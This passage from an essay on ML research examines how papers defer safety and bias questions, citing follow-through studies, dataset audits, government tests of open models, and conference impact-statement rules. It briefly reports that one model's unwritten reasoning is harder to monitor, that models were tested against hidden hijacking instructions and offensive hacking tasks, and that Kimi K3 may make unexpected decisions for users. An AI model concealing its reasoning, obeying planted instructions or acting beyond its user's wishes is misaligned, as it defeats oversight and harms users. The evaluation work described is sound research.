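Much less is public about the people who do this work than about the models they test. They may spend their days reading violent or abusive text, as may the data workers who label such material for filters. Reuel and colleagues found that developers generally report little about labour conditions, among other subjects. When a paper leaves toxic output to "human review", the work therefore falls to people whose pay, training and support readers usually can't check.

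### When a system card counts as doing the work

Judging a large laboratory by its capability papers alone would be unfair, because it may publish safety work elsewhere. Of the 2,328 safety papers in the three-conference count, 107 have authors at Google DeepMind, 74 have authors at OpenAI and 51 have authors at Anthropic. These companies also publish system cards, long documents that accompany a new model and describe its tests and safeguards. When a short technical paper has no section on misuse, a separate document may cover the subject in detail.

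Such a document counts as action if it reports a test or safeguard for the same system and is available by the time people can use it. Specialists elsewhere in the company can write it, but the paper should tell readers where to find it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 is a good example. As Lindsey notes, it includes the finding about unwritten reasoning, which makes the company's product harder to monitor.

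A paper that says only that a system card will follow defers the work until the card appears. Even then, the card may mention a subject without giving the information readers need. The system card for OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models listed public internet material, data from partners, and information from users and paid trainers as the sources of their data. In Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, the assessors gave this description a score of zero for explaining how the company acquired the data. A fairness researcher could not have used it as a starting point for finding out which groups the data under-represents.

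The company chooses what goes into the card, including which outside findings to report. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that it reports outside assessors' findings "where possible and relevant", so OpenAI decides when reporting them is possible and relevant. When evaluators also publish their own account, readers can compare it with the company's.

A system card can also settle a safety question for one system and leave it open for others trained the same way. Suppose a company publishes a faster method for training models, along with a system card for a chatbot it trained with that method. The card may show that the chatbot, with its filters on, refuses to help with weapons. But another company can use the method to train a model with no filters, and the card doesn't show whether the method itself makes dangerous behaviour more likely. The first company has addressed the safety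 of its chatbot but deferred or omitted the question about its method. It could answer that question by training two otherwise identical models, one with the new method and one with the old, and reporting how both behave without safeguards.

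## How much of the deferred work gets done, and how late?

In 2021, Bronskill and colleagues left uncertainty in meta-learning to further study. To find out whether anyone did that study, a researcher would have to write down the exact question, decide what counts as an answer, set a time limit, and search later work. Without a time limit, no question could be called abandoned, because someone might still take it up. Measuring how much deferred work gets done would mean repeating this for hundreds of papers.

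Citation counts are a poor measure of how much deferred work gets done, because most people who cite a paper are not doing the work it called for. Suray, Klemmer and colleagues (2024), in *How the Future Works at SOUPS*, checked 978 publications that cited papers from a 2019 conference on how people use security and privacy tools. Only seven carried out a suggestion for future work and acknowledged where it came from. One of the conference papers, on password managers, made five suggestions and had 141 citations, but none of the citing publications both carried out one of those suggestions and acknowledged its source.

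A search through citations can also miss completed work, since researchers may answer a question without having read the paper that raised it. A useful search must therefore include papers that don't cite the original.

### Two counts of what happened to future work

Suray and colleagues found 129 suggestions for future work in 26 of the conference's 27 papers. By December 2023, other publications had carried out and acknowledged eight of them, or 6%. This is a low estimate of how much got done, because Suray and colleagues searched only citing papers and did not count the far more common cases in which a citing paper did something similar without mentioning the suggestion. One person made most of the judgements.

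Boriceanu, Creanga and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping the Afterlife of Future Work Statements in NLP Research*, used a language model to extract 72,070 suggestions for future work from 23,113 language technology papers published between 1979 and 2025. For each suggestion, they looked for later papers that cited the original or had a similar abstract. Based on the abstracts, the model classified half of the suggestions as at least partly taken up by these later papers.

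| Suggestions | Number | Share taken up |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All | 72,070 | 50.0% |
| Apply the method in practice | 4,096 | 65.8% |
| Extend the work | 21,800 | 53.8% |
| Pursue a new direction | 10,643 | 53.7% |
| Fix a limitation | 35,529 | 44.7% |

The 50% figure probably overstates how much of the deferred work was done. It includes verdicts of "partial", which the model was told to give only to papers on the same topic where "the specific work is not actually done". Boriceanu and colleagues don't report how many verdicts were partial.

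Two people checked 200 of the model's decisions. The stricter checker accepted 73 of the 100 suggestions that the model had marked as taken up, which would lower the overall uptake rate to about 37%. The more lenient checker accepted 79, and also accepted 23 of 50 near misses that the model had rejected, while the stricter one accepted none of them. By the lenient standard, the rate could be anywhere from about 40% to just over 60%, depending on how common near misses are in the full collection.

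The author ranking in the paper's appendix is another reason to prefer the lower figures. The model counted one researcher's eight papers as taking up 1,042 suggestions made by other people, or about 130 per paper. A single paper is unlikely to take up that many, so a few of the abstracts were probably broad enough to resemble many suggestions.

When someone did take up a suggestion, the median delay was two years. About 63% of these follow-ups came within two years and 79% within five. Only 3% took between six and ten years, but 18% are recorded as taking more than ten. Real delays are unlikely to become rare and then common again, so many of the longest ones are probably errors. Boriceanu and colleagues suspect that wrong publication dates explain a few extreme cases.

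Authors rarely did the deferred work themselves. In 93% of the cases where the model found a follow-up, the later paper shared no author with the original. False matches inflate that figure, because a paper matched by mistake will usually have different authors. But even if 27% of all matches were false and none of those shared an author with the original, about 90% of the real follow-ups would still be by other people.

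Of the 129 suggestions that Suray and colleagues collected, 121 named nobody more specific than the research community to do the work. In the other eight, authors said they would do it themselves, but Suray and colleagues found no later publication that carried out any of the eight and acknowledged the suggestion. Some of these authors may have done the work without saying so, since Suray and colleagues noticed that people seldom mention earlier suggestions, including their own.

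### No rate for safety

Neither study separated questions about safety, bias or interpretability from the rest, and nobody seems to have published a follow-through rate for them. Existing counts can show roughly how often authors put such questions off, but not how often anyone answers them. Chen and Gurevych's audit of rebuttal promises doesn't provide that rate either, because it checked only the final version of the same paper.

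Boriceanu and colleagues used software to sort most of the suggestions into 14 themes, which provide the closest thing to a safety rate. "Adversarial attack defense" had the lowest rate, at 37.3%, and "Cross-cultural bias detection" had a rate of 44.1%. The highest was 62.5%, for a long-established problem in working out who did what to whom in a sentence. None of the themes was about interpretability.

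These differences are suggestive at best. A language model named the themes, and each one groups together unlike items. The bias theme, for example, includes a call to study more languages and cultures before drawing global conclusions, which could come from a paper unrelated to unfair treatment. Research on bias and attacks may also be newer on average, so others have had less time to respond.

Still, there are reasons to expect a lower rate for safety. Boriceanu and colleagues note that the themes with high rates tend to have shared tests and an active community, while defences have to keep up with changing attacks. They also suggest that a known weakness can be hard to turn into a paper. Many deferred safety questions have this problem. For example, checking a method for bias may take three months and find nothing wrong, which would probably be harder to publish than applying the method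 to legal documents.

### word2vec, 2013 to 2016

Individual cases can show the consequences of a delay, but not how often deferred work gets done. In 2013, researchers at Google introduced word2vec, a method that turns each word into a list of numbers, called a vector, so that words used in similar ways get similar vectors. They showed that simple arithmetic on the vectors could complete analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". They did not discuss what other associations with men and women the vectors might encode, so this is an omission rather than a deferral.

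Another team did that work about three years later. In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2016) used word vectors to generate pairs of supposed female and male counterparts, and asked people to rate them. All ten raters called "midwife" and "doctor" a biased pair, and nine said the same of "registered nurse" and "physician". By then word vectors were standard in language software, so the same associations could have reached search engines and other products whose builders never looked for them.

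Bolukbasi and colleagues developed a correction for gender bias in already-trained word vectors. Before the correction, at least seven raters objected to 20 or more of the word pairs in the analogies. Afterwards they objected to seven, including "colts" and "mares". The ratings cover only analogies, so they don't show how much bias remained in other uses of the vectors. The correction did nothing for people who kept using the uncorrected vectors, and there seems to be no count of how many switched.

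### 80 Million Tiny Images, 2008 to 2020

Antonio Torralba and colleagues published the dataset 80 Million Tiny Images in 2008. Its pictures were thumbnails of 32 by 32 pixels, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). The labels came from WordNet, a database of English words that includes slurs.

Nobody audited the collection for twelve years, until Vinay Prabhu and Abeba Birhane did so in *Large image datasets* (2020). The paper lists 79 million images in about 76,000 categories, and no pictures of people who had consented. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) reports that their findings included categories named with racist and misogynistic slurs, and sexual photographs taken without the subject's consent. The slurs were in the list of labels, so anyone who had searched it in 2008 could have found them in an afternoon.

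*Automating Ambiguity* (2022), which describes the audit from the auditors' side, reports that the dataset's creators withdrew it as soon as the audit's preprint appeared. They did not try to clean it, explaining that there were too many images and that the images were so small that people could hardly make out what was in them. This reasoning is sound, but it applied just as well when they released the dataset.

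By 2020, researchers had drawn two smaller datasets from the collection, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and used them in a great many image-recognition papers. Withdrawing the collection did not remove the copies people already had. The NeurIPS 2021 team that replaced the dataset after an ethics review had used it in a paper written a year after its creators withdrew it.

### GLM-5.2, June to July 2026

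Much shorter delays are possible when a government institute is watching for new models. The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model on 16 June 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) then tested it, and notes in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) that the developer had reported no benchmark results for three subjects:

- cyber capabilities, such as turning a software flaw into a working attack
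- agent security, meaning resistance to hidden instructions in emails or documents that try to hijack the model
- safeguards against misuse

Z.ai may have run such tests privately. But anyone deciding whether to install the model could not see the results.

CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it never refused on ten tasks that involved building an attack step by step. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. None of the publicly known hijacking attacks succeeded against it, a favorable result that Z.ai could have reported itself.

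CAISI, an American agency, has an interest in how a Chinese competitor looks, though the favourable results suggest that it wasn't only looking for faults. It probably understated how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested only the version with built-in safeguards, which people who run their own copy can remove. The assessment doesn't cover bias.

The report is dated 8 July, 22 days after the release, but it quotes Z.ai's market value as of 17 July, so the public version must have appeared at least a month after the release. CAISI gives no download figures. It considered GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model available when it came out, and a rival developer was using the model as a point of comparison by 16 July. It is not clear whether the findings changed any later GLM model.

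Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi K3* (2026), presented a large model and promised to release its weights by 27 July. The post has long lists of capability results but no safety tests, although Moonshot AI said a technical report would give more details of its evaluations. One of the three limitations the post mentions is that K3 may make "unexpected decisions on the user's behalf". Moonshot AI leaves this problem to users, telling developers who need an agent to stay within limits to write stricter instructions for it.

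On 23 July, a week after Kimi K3's launch and four days before its weights were due to be released, CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) published a *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder reported in *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* that the model helped with offensive hacking tasks without refusing. In principle, Moonshot AI had time to respond to these outside findings before the release.

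Tests of GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have continued. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a paper on another open model family, ran both through 311 agent tasks that included malicious requests and hidden instructions, as a comparison for its own models.

### Why these cases can't give a rate

People remember word2vec and 80 Million Tiny Images as examples of deferred work because somebody eventually did the work. A dataset from 2008 that nobody has audited doesn't become a known example. Both were also unusually prominent, so they attracted scrutiny that an ordinary conference paper never gets. A follow-through rate calculated from such cases would be 100%, because the sample would leave out the work nobody did.

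The delays of twelve years, three years and a few weeks don't establish that deferred questions are being answered faster. Any question already answered about a model from June 2026 must have had a short delay, because those that take longer are still unanswered. Models like GLM-5.2 do now get outside tests within weeks, which is an improvement on 2008, but it is unknown whether new clustering algorithms get outside tests any sooner than before.

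### A sample that could give a rate

A fair estimate would start from the deferrals and not from the answers. Researchers would draw them at random before knowing what became of any of them. The size of the sample depends on the rate they expect and the precision they want. For a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus *d* around a rate *p*, the usual formula is

*n* = 1.96² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*².

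With a rate of 20% and a margin of 5 percentage points, this is 3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025, or about 246 deferrals.

| True rate of follow-through | Deferrals needed for a margin of 5 points |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 139 |
| 20% | 246 |
| 30% | 323 |
| 50% | 385 |

The formula assumes that the deferrals are independent, so it would be safest to take only one from each paper. Some will also be too vague for anyone to judge whether later work answered them. Suray and colleagues classed 31 of their 129 suggestions, or 24%, as broad or ambiguous because they stated neither a research objective nor a method. Even so, two of the eight suggestions that other publications carried out and acknowledged were in this group. If researchers had to set aside 24% of deferrals about harm, they would need to draw about 324 to get 246 they could follow. They should report the ones they set aside as a separate result,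 since a paper that states a question too vaguely to follow has also failed to hand it over.

The impact statements from NeurIPS 2020 would make a good starting list. Ashurst and colleagues have collected all 1,898, and more than five years have passed since then. In the sample that Nanayakkara and colleagues read, up to 31% of statements recommended a way to reduce harm. At that rate, researchers would have to read roughly 1,000 statements to find 324 recommendations. They would need to read more if many of the papers weren't capability papers, and fewer if they also counted deferrals that recommend nothing.

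Existing collections of future-work passages would save some of the reading. Boriceanu and colleagues have released theirs, and *FutureGen* (Al Azher, Mokarrama and colleagues, 2025) gathered passages from 1,000 NeurIPS papers from 2021 and 2022, along with the papers' reviews. But *FutureGen* searched for labelled sections and for the word "future". That search would miss many deferrals to users and companies, because a sentence like "practitioners should check their data for bias" defers a question without using that word.

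Researchers also have to look for answers outside papers. CAISI published its results on GLM-5.2 as a government report, and companies put theirs in system cards. Five years is a reasonable limit for the search, because nearly four fifths of the follow-ups that Boriceanu and colleagues detected came within that time. Researchers should also record when people began using the method, since an answer in year four is of little use to a hospital that installed the system in year one.

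The hardest part would be agreeing on what counts as an answer. One workable test is whether someone has published a result on the named question, for the same method or a close successor. A finding of no bias or of severe bias would count, but a general paper on bias in the same field would not. The meta-learning paper's question would count as answered if someone had measured how reliable the confidence estimates are from that method or one built on it.

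Mistakes in applying the test could easily matter more than sample size. If the true rate is 20% and the judges wrongly credit one in ten of the unanswered questions, they would report 28%. That 8-point error is larger than the 5-point margin that the 246 deferrals were meant to secure. Two people should therefore judge every case separately, after practising on examples with agreed answers. The two checkers in the study by Boriceanu and colleagues reached a kappa of only 0.38, using a looser definition.

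The same researchers could find out whether safety questions are followed up less often than others by also sampling ordinary suggestions for future work from the same papers. They would need about 291 of each to have an 80% chance of telling a rate of 20% from one of 30%. They would still miss tests that companies ran but never published, though they could find some of these by asking the people who wrote each sampled paper and any company known to use the method.

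## Do rules and reviews make authors do more of the work themselves?

Authors who defer a question seldom name anyone to answer it, so conferences might get more answers by making authors do the work before publication. NeurIPS and ICML both have rules about harm, and the 2020 NeurIPS requirement clearly made authors write more about it. There is much less evidence that any rule has made them run more tests or build more safeguards. The best evidence comes from a university grant programme, which reviews projects before the research begins.

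### What the rules require

NeurIPS rejects any submission that lacks a checklist, but in its 2026 template it tells authors that answering "no" or "n/a" is generally not grounds for rejection if they add a justification of a sentence or two. It warns them that reviewers will view a "no" unfavorably on two questions, which ask whether the abstract matches the results and whether others could reproduce the experiments. The questions on societal impact and safeguards carry no such warning, so authors can see which answers matter for acceptance.

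The societal impact question also makes an exception for foundational research. NeurIPS expects many papers to be "not tied to particular applications, let alone deployments", and asks authors to point out a harmful application only if there is a direct path to it. Authors who find a negative impact "could also discuss" ways to reduce it, but they can comply fully by naming the harm and leaving it to somebody else.

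The NeurIPS code of ethics is more demanding. It tells researchers to inspect their models and datasets for any bias they suspect, and to "recommend or implement" protection against security risks. But the checklist covers the entire code with one question. Yang and colleagues, whose theoretical paper had a convincing "n/a" on societal impact, answered "yes" to the ethics question, explaining that they had released no risky model and had used only standard public image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

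Both benchmarks come from 80 Million Tiny Images, which its creators withdrew in 2020. The code says that researchers should no longer use withdrawn datasets, except to audit them, but it doesn't say whether this applies to smaller datasets drawn from them. Yang and colleagues may well have followed the code, but a single "yes" can't show whether they, or anyone else, considered this question.

ICML requires an impact statement in every paper and doesn't count it towards the page limit. It also supplies a standard statement that authors can copy word for word. Authors who use it state that their goal is to advance machine learning and that their work has many potential consequences for society, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML intends this statement for papers whose consequences are already well established in the field, and warns that it will be visible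 if anyone flags the paper for ethics review.

The standard text doesn't deny that the work has consequences, but it doesn't assign responsibility for them to anyone. This makes it closest to an omission, although the conference has approved the wording in advance.

*Tool-Genesis* (2026), a preprint about testing AI agents that build their own tools, has ICML's instructions for writing an impact statement where the statement itself should be. The instructions include the reminder that a statement is required. This is only one preprint, and its authors may have corrected it since.

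Nobody appears to have published a count of how many ICML papers from 2024 to 2026 use the standard text. A simple text search for both "none of which we feel" and the wording in an older version of the template, "none which we feel", could provide one. For 2026, ICML is also publishing the original submission of each accepted paper alongside the final version, so the same search could show how many authors replaced the standard text after review. This would be some of the most direct evidence available on whether reviewers change what authors write.

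ICML also relaxed its guidance on harm in 2025, expecting less of authors in that year's *Publication Ethics* than in an earlier version. Its *Research Ethics* page for 2026 repeats the 2025 wording on each of the points below.

| Subject | Before 2025 | 2025 and 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mitigation | Authors are "expected to elaborate on" it | Authors are "strongly encouraged" to propose it where feasible |
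| General-purpose methods | No special provision | Unforeseeable or speculative risks "need not be addressed comprehensively" |
| Bias, for example in hiring | Acknowledge it and ideally analyse it | The same, if the analysis is feasible and within a reasonable scope |
| Applications such as weapons | Discuss the risks and recommend ways to reduce them | Discuss the risks; recommendations are optional |

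The provision for general-purpose methods is defensible, since nobody can foresee every use of a new training algorithm. But authors decide which risks are speculative, and the word "comprehensively" leaves it unclear whether they should mention such risks at all. In effect, ICML has accepted one of the most common arguments in impact statements, that authors can't be held responsible for uses outside the intended setting. ICML became stricter in one respect, by making authors responsible for complying with the European Union's AI Act where it applies.

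### When NeurIPS made statements optional

NeurIPS required societal impact statements in 2020 and made them optional in 2021, which is the closest thing to a test of compulsory statements. Ashurst and colleagues found that about 90% of accepted papers in 2020 made some attempt at one. Liu and colleagues' search detected no discussion of societal impact in about two thirds of the 2021 papers, but it may have missed some discussions, so the true share without any could be as low as about half.

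The drop was therefore between 43 and 57 percentage points. The different counting methods can't explain a drop that large, so many authors in 2020 must have written a statement because the rule required it.

The comparison doesn't show that authors thought less about harm after the rule ended. Someone who wrote "we foresee no negative impact" in 2020 and nothing in 2021 may have given the matter equally little thought both years. Someone else may have thought hard about the checklist NeurIPS introduced in 2021 and concluded that a theorem about convergence left nothing to discuss. Both 2021 papers would be counted as having no statement.

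The median statement was somewhat shorter in 2021, when statements were optional, than in 2020, when they were required. Authors may have had less room in 2021, but these figures provide no evidence that an optional rule selects for thoughtful authors.

It is also unknown whether the compulsory rule led to more action. Liu and colleagues counted the mitigations that authors had carried out in 2021, but nobody seems to have done the same for 2020. Someone could settle this by applying the same definitions to the 2020 statements.

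NeurIPS required changes to a few papers in 2020. The organisers sent ethics advisers 13 flagged papers with strong technical reviews, about one in 700 of that year's submissions. Prunkl and colleagues report that NeurIPS rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors revised the impact statement or removed problematic datasets. Prunkl and colleagues don't say how many of the seven had to remove datasets, which changes the research and not just the text.

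### Reviewing a project before it starts

In *ESR*, Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) describe their Ethics and Society Review at Stanford University. It covers grants from a major AI funding programme run by the university's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), which doesn't release the money until the review is complete. Applicants describe the risks their project poses to society and how they plan to reduce them. A panel of researchers from several fields then comments, sometimes over several rounds.

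The panel deliberately reviews projects at the proposal stage. Bernstein and colleagues call conference requirements worthwhile but object that they are "only enforced at the end of the research process". If a team wants to infer people's wellbeing from their phones, but its recruitment plan would miss most people on low incomes, the panel can ask for a commitment to recruit them. A conference reviewer who notices the same gap two years later can ask for little more than a sentence in the limitations section.

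The review handled 41 proposals in its first year. Stanford University's *Ethics and Society Review* page reports a survey and interviews with researchers who had been through it:

| Response | Share | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Willing to submit future projects to the review | 100% | 87% to 100% |
| Felt that it had influenced the design of their project | 58% | 37% to 77% |

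The intervals are consistent with a sample of 26 people, 15 of whom reported an influence on their design. The panel most often raised harms to minority groups, the inclusion of diverse stakeholders, dual use (when a beneficial technology could also serve a harmful purpose) and representation in datasets.

In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Q&A*, Michael Bernstein says he expected complaints about red tape and was surprised not to get them. The unanimous willingness to go through the review again is less informative than it looks, since anyone who wanted another grant from the programme would have had to do so. The 58% is more interesting because it concerns the research itself, but it still reflects the opinions of a small group at one university, with no comparison group. "Influenced" could also mean anything from a new dataset to a reworded consent form.

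Later evaluations add little on this point. Stanford HAI's *Response to NSF's Request for Information on Research Ethics* (2024), written for the US National Science Foundation, draws on five years of running the review to explain how the process has changed since 2020 and what administrative difficulties came with it. There seems to be no published check of whether funded teams kept their commitments. HAI could check this fairly easily, because it knows what each team promised and which papers came out of the grant.

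Asking researchers about risks early is not enough by itself. Prunkl and colleagues describe a British trial, studied by Owen and Goldberg, in which nanoscience researchers had to list their project's risks when applying for a grant. Although the form explicitly covered environmental and societal risks, very few applicants mentioned the environment, none mentioned future effects on society, and most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety. In interviews, they said they had felt "out of their depth". The applicants who engaged more fully had brought in specialists from other disciplines. This suggests that Stanford's panel may matter as much as its timing, though nobody has compared the two schemes.

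### Having a language model check the form

In 2024 NeurIPS tried giving authors automated feedback on their checklists. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* describes the experiment. Volunteers uploaded their papers and filled-in checklists before submitting to the conference. For each of the 15 questions, GPT-4, then a leading OpenAI model, read the paper, compared the authors' answer with the text and suggested improvements. Reviewers did not see the feedback.

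Authors made 234 submissions, covering 184 different papers. About 70% of the 63 people who answered a survey afterwards said the feedback was useful and that they would change their paper or checklist because of it. Of the 52 responses that described problems, 20 mentioned inaccuracy and 14 mentioned excessive strictness. The complaints about strictness are understandable, because the assistant flagged at least eight of each team's 15 answers as needing improvement, and 12 or more for over half of the teams.

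The researchers could also see what changed in the 40 cases where authors submitted the same paper twice. In 39 of these, they rewrote at least one justification, and more than half of the rewritten justifications at least doubled in length. In 22 cases they changed at least one answer. Three teams switched their answer on societal impact from "n/a" to "yes", but they may have added a discussion of harm to the paper or just noticed one that was already there.

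Of 35 survey responses that described planned changes, 14 were about better justifications on the checklist and 6 were about more detail on experiments, data or computing. No more than two mentioned the discussion of limitations. The study therefore measured opinions and text. Nobody reported running a new test for bias or misuse, which isn't surprising because NeurIPS announced the assistant only eight days before the abstract deadline.

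The assistant was also least reliable on ethics. When the researchers ran it several times on the same papers, its scores for 14 of the 15 questions varied much less between runs than between papers. On the remaining question, about the code of ethics, the score could depend as much on the run as on the paper. The researchers also found that authors could get better scores by having a language model rewrite their justifications with invented details.

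GPT-4 is far behind current models, so its error rate is weak evidence of what such a tool could do in 2026. But a better model wouldn't change how late in a project the tool is used. Other tools, such as the REAL ML worksheets on limitations, are designed for use earlier, but the evidence for them is even weaker.

### Objections to compulsory statements

Prunkl and colleagues saw promise in the 2020 requirement but thought its success was far from guaranteed. They worried that adding a statement to a finished paper could teach researchers to treat ethics as a formality. They noted that Britain's main research funder had dropped a similar section from its grant applications because it wanted applicants to build impact into the project itself. A shallow statement may also be worse than none if it gives readers a false sense of security.

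They suggest explaining the purpose of the statements, publishing good examples, offering training and perhaps awarding prizes. They also warn that overly prescriptive guidance could produce boilerplate. ICML itself wrote boilerplate for authors to use.

In *A suggestion on how to improve the broader impacts statement requirement*, Jessica Hullman, who helped to analyse the NeurIPS 2020 statements, proposes instead that authors discuss possible harms in their related work section, citing researchers who have studied them. Machine learning researchers already know how to review a literature, and they expect reviewers to object if they miss something relevant. They also tend to write that section early.

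One commenter on the post predicted that authors would all copy the same few citations, good or bad, and claimed that this already happens with some well-known critical papers. That seems likely, but even a routine citation would lead readers to someone who had studied the problem, unlike ICML's standard sentence.

Another objection is the burden on authors. If each of the roughly 9,400 submissions in 2020 took one hour, the statements would have taken about five working years in total. Prunkl and colleagues concede that authors under deadline pressure will put their effort into the paper when the statement hardly affects acceptance. They reply that the burden should fall as guidance improves, and that a requirement should continue only if its benefits outweigh its drawbacks. Conferences can also excuse papers that have little to discuss, as both NeurIPS and ICML do, but authors who do need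 to write a statement can use the same exemption to avoid it.

Critics also fear that reviewers will judge papers by their politics. Prunkl and colleagues take this seriously and worry about polarisation within the field. They point out that even institutional review boards, which answer a much narrower question, often disagree with one another. They also cite a 2015 dispute over a study of internet censorship that had used the browsers of thousands of people around the world without their knowledge. The conference's committee had no settled norm to apply, and after long debate it published the paper with a statement noting the ethical controversy.

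They recommend clear criteria, openness about how a statement affects the decision, and reviewers from outside the field. NeurIPS and ICML also help protect authors from hostile reviewers by not allowing ethics reviewers to reject papers, but this means authors risk very little by writing a poor statement. A conference probably can't remove one problem without making the other worse unless it agrees on criteria specific enough for two reviewers with different politics to reach the same verdict.

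A harder objection is that nobody has shown that the statements work. In another comment on Hullman's post, a reader asks what the statements have achieved after thousands of hours of effort, and suggests excusing a random half of NeurIPS papers from the requirement. Hullman also doubts that the exercise is useful in its present form.

Such an experiment is practical, since NeurIPS already runs randomised trials of its review process. It would have to be large because the outcome is rare. If 0.7% of papers report a mitigation that the authors carried out, as the estimate for 2021 suggests, the organisers would need about 3,300 papers in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a doubling. NeurIPS receives enough submissions for that. The organisers would also have to tell authors their group many months ahead, because authors who hear about a requirement in the last week can only add text.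 A funder could run a cleaner trial by sending a random half of its approved projects through a review like Stanford's and comparing the finished papers.

### A checklist of promises

After their audit suggested that about a quarter of rebuttal promises never reach the final paper, Chen and Gurevych proposed an "Author Commitment Checklist" to hold authors to what they tell reviewers. A language model would extract the promises from each rebuttal and show them to the authors when they upload the camera-ready version. It would then check the paper and list any that seemed to be missing. Authors could respond that a promise no longer applied or that the model had made a mistake.

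A journal can hold a paper back until it includes the tests reviewers ask for, as *Nature* could with DeepSeek-R1, but conferences usually decide before they see the final version. ICML tells authors that after acceptance they may make the changes reviewers suggested but "are not required to". It relies on publishing the rebuttal and both versions of the paper to keep authors accountable, but few readers will compare all three.

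Chen and Gurevych estimate that checking promises with software would cost less than three cents per paper for EMNLP, and even ten times that would be trivial. Accuracy is more of a problem. They argue that models that are right about 75% of the time would spare most authors excessive false alarms. But ICLR authors made almost 12 promises per paper, so at that accuracy a typical team would get about three wrong verdicts, some of them false alarms and others broken promises that the software missed. Newer models should do better, but some promises are probably too vague for anyone to judge.

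The checklist would be good at catching things that authors forgot. A team that promised a paragraph on misuse and ran out of time would get a reminder while it could still write one. The checklist would also expose a missing bias test if the authors had clearly promised one. It would not catch a harm that no reviewer raised, or a promised discussion that turned out to be a single empty sentence.

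Chen and Gurevych hope the checklist would discourage promises authors don't mean to keep, but it might also discourage some they do mean to keep. Suppose a reviewer asks whether a face recogniser works equally well on all skin tones, and the authors have four days to reply. If they promise to test this and can't complete the test for lack of suitable photographs, the checklist records a broken promise. If they promise only to discuss the question as future work, one sentence in the final paper keeps the promise. A cautious team would promise the discussion and put off a test it would otherwise have attempted.

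The proposal partly addresses this problem, because Chen and Gurevych want authors to report experiments that failed or were uninformative, and don't want conferences to punish every gap. A conference could go further by listing the reviewers' requests as well as the authors' promises. The request for a skin-tone test would then stay on the list however the authors replied, and they would have to mark it as done, attempted or declined. No conference appears to have tried either version.
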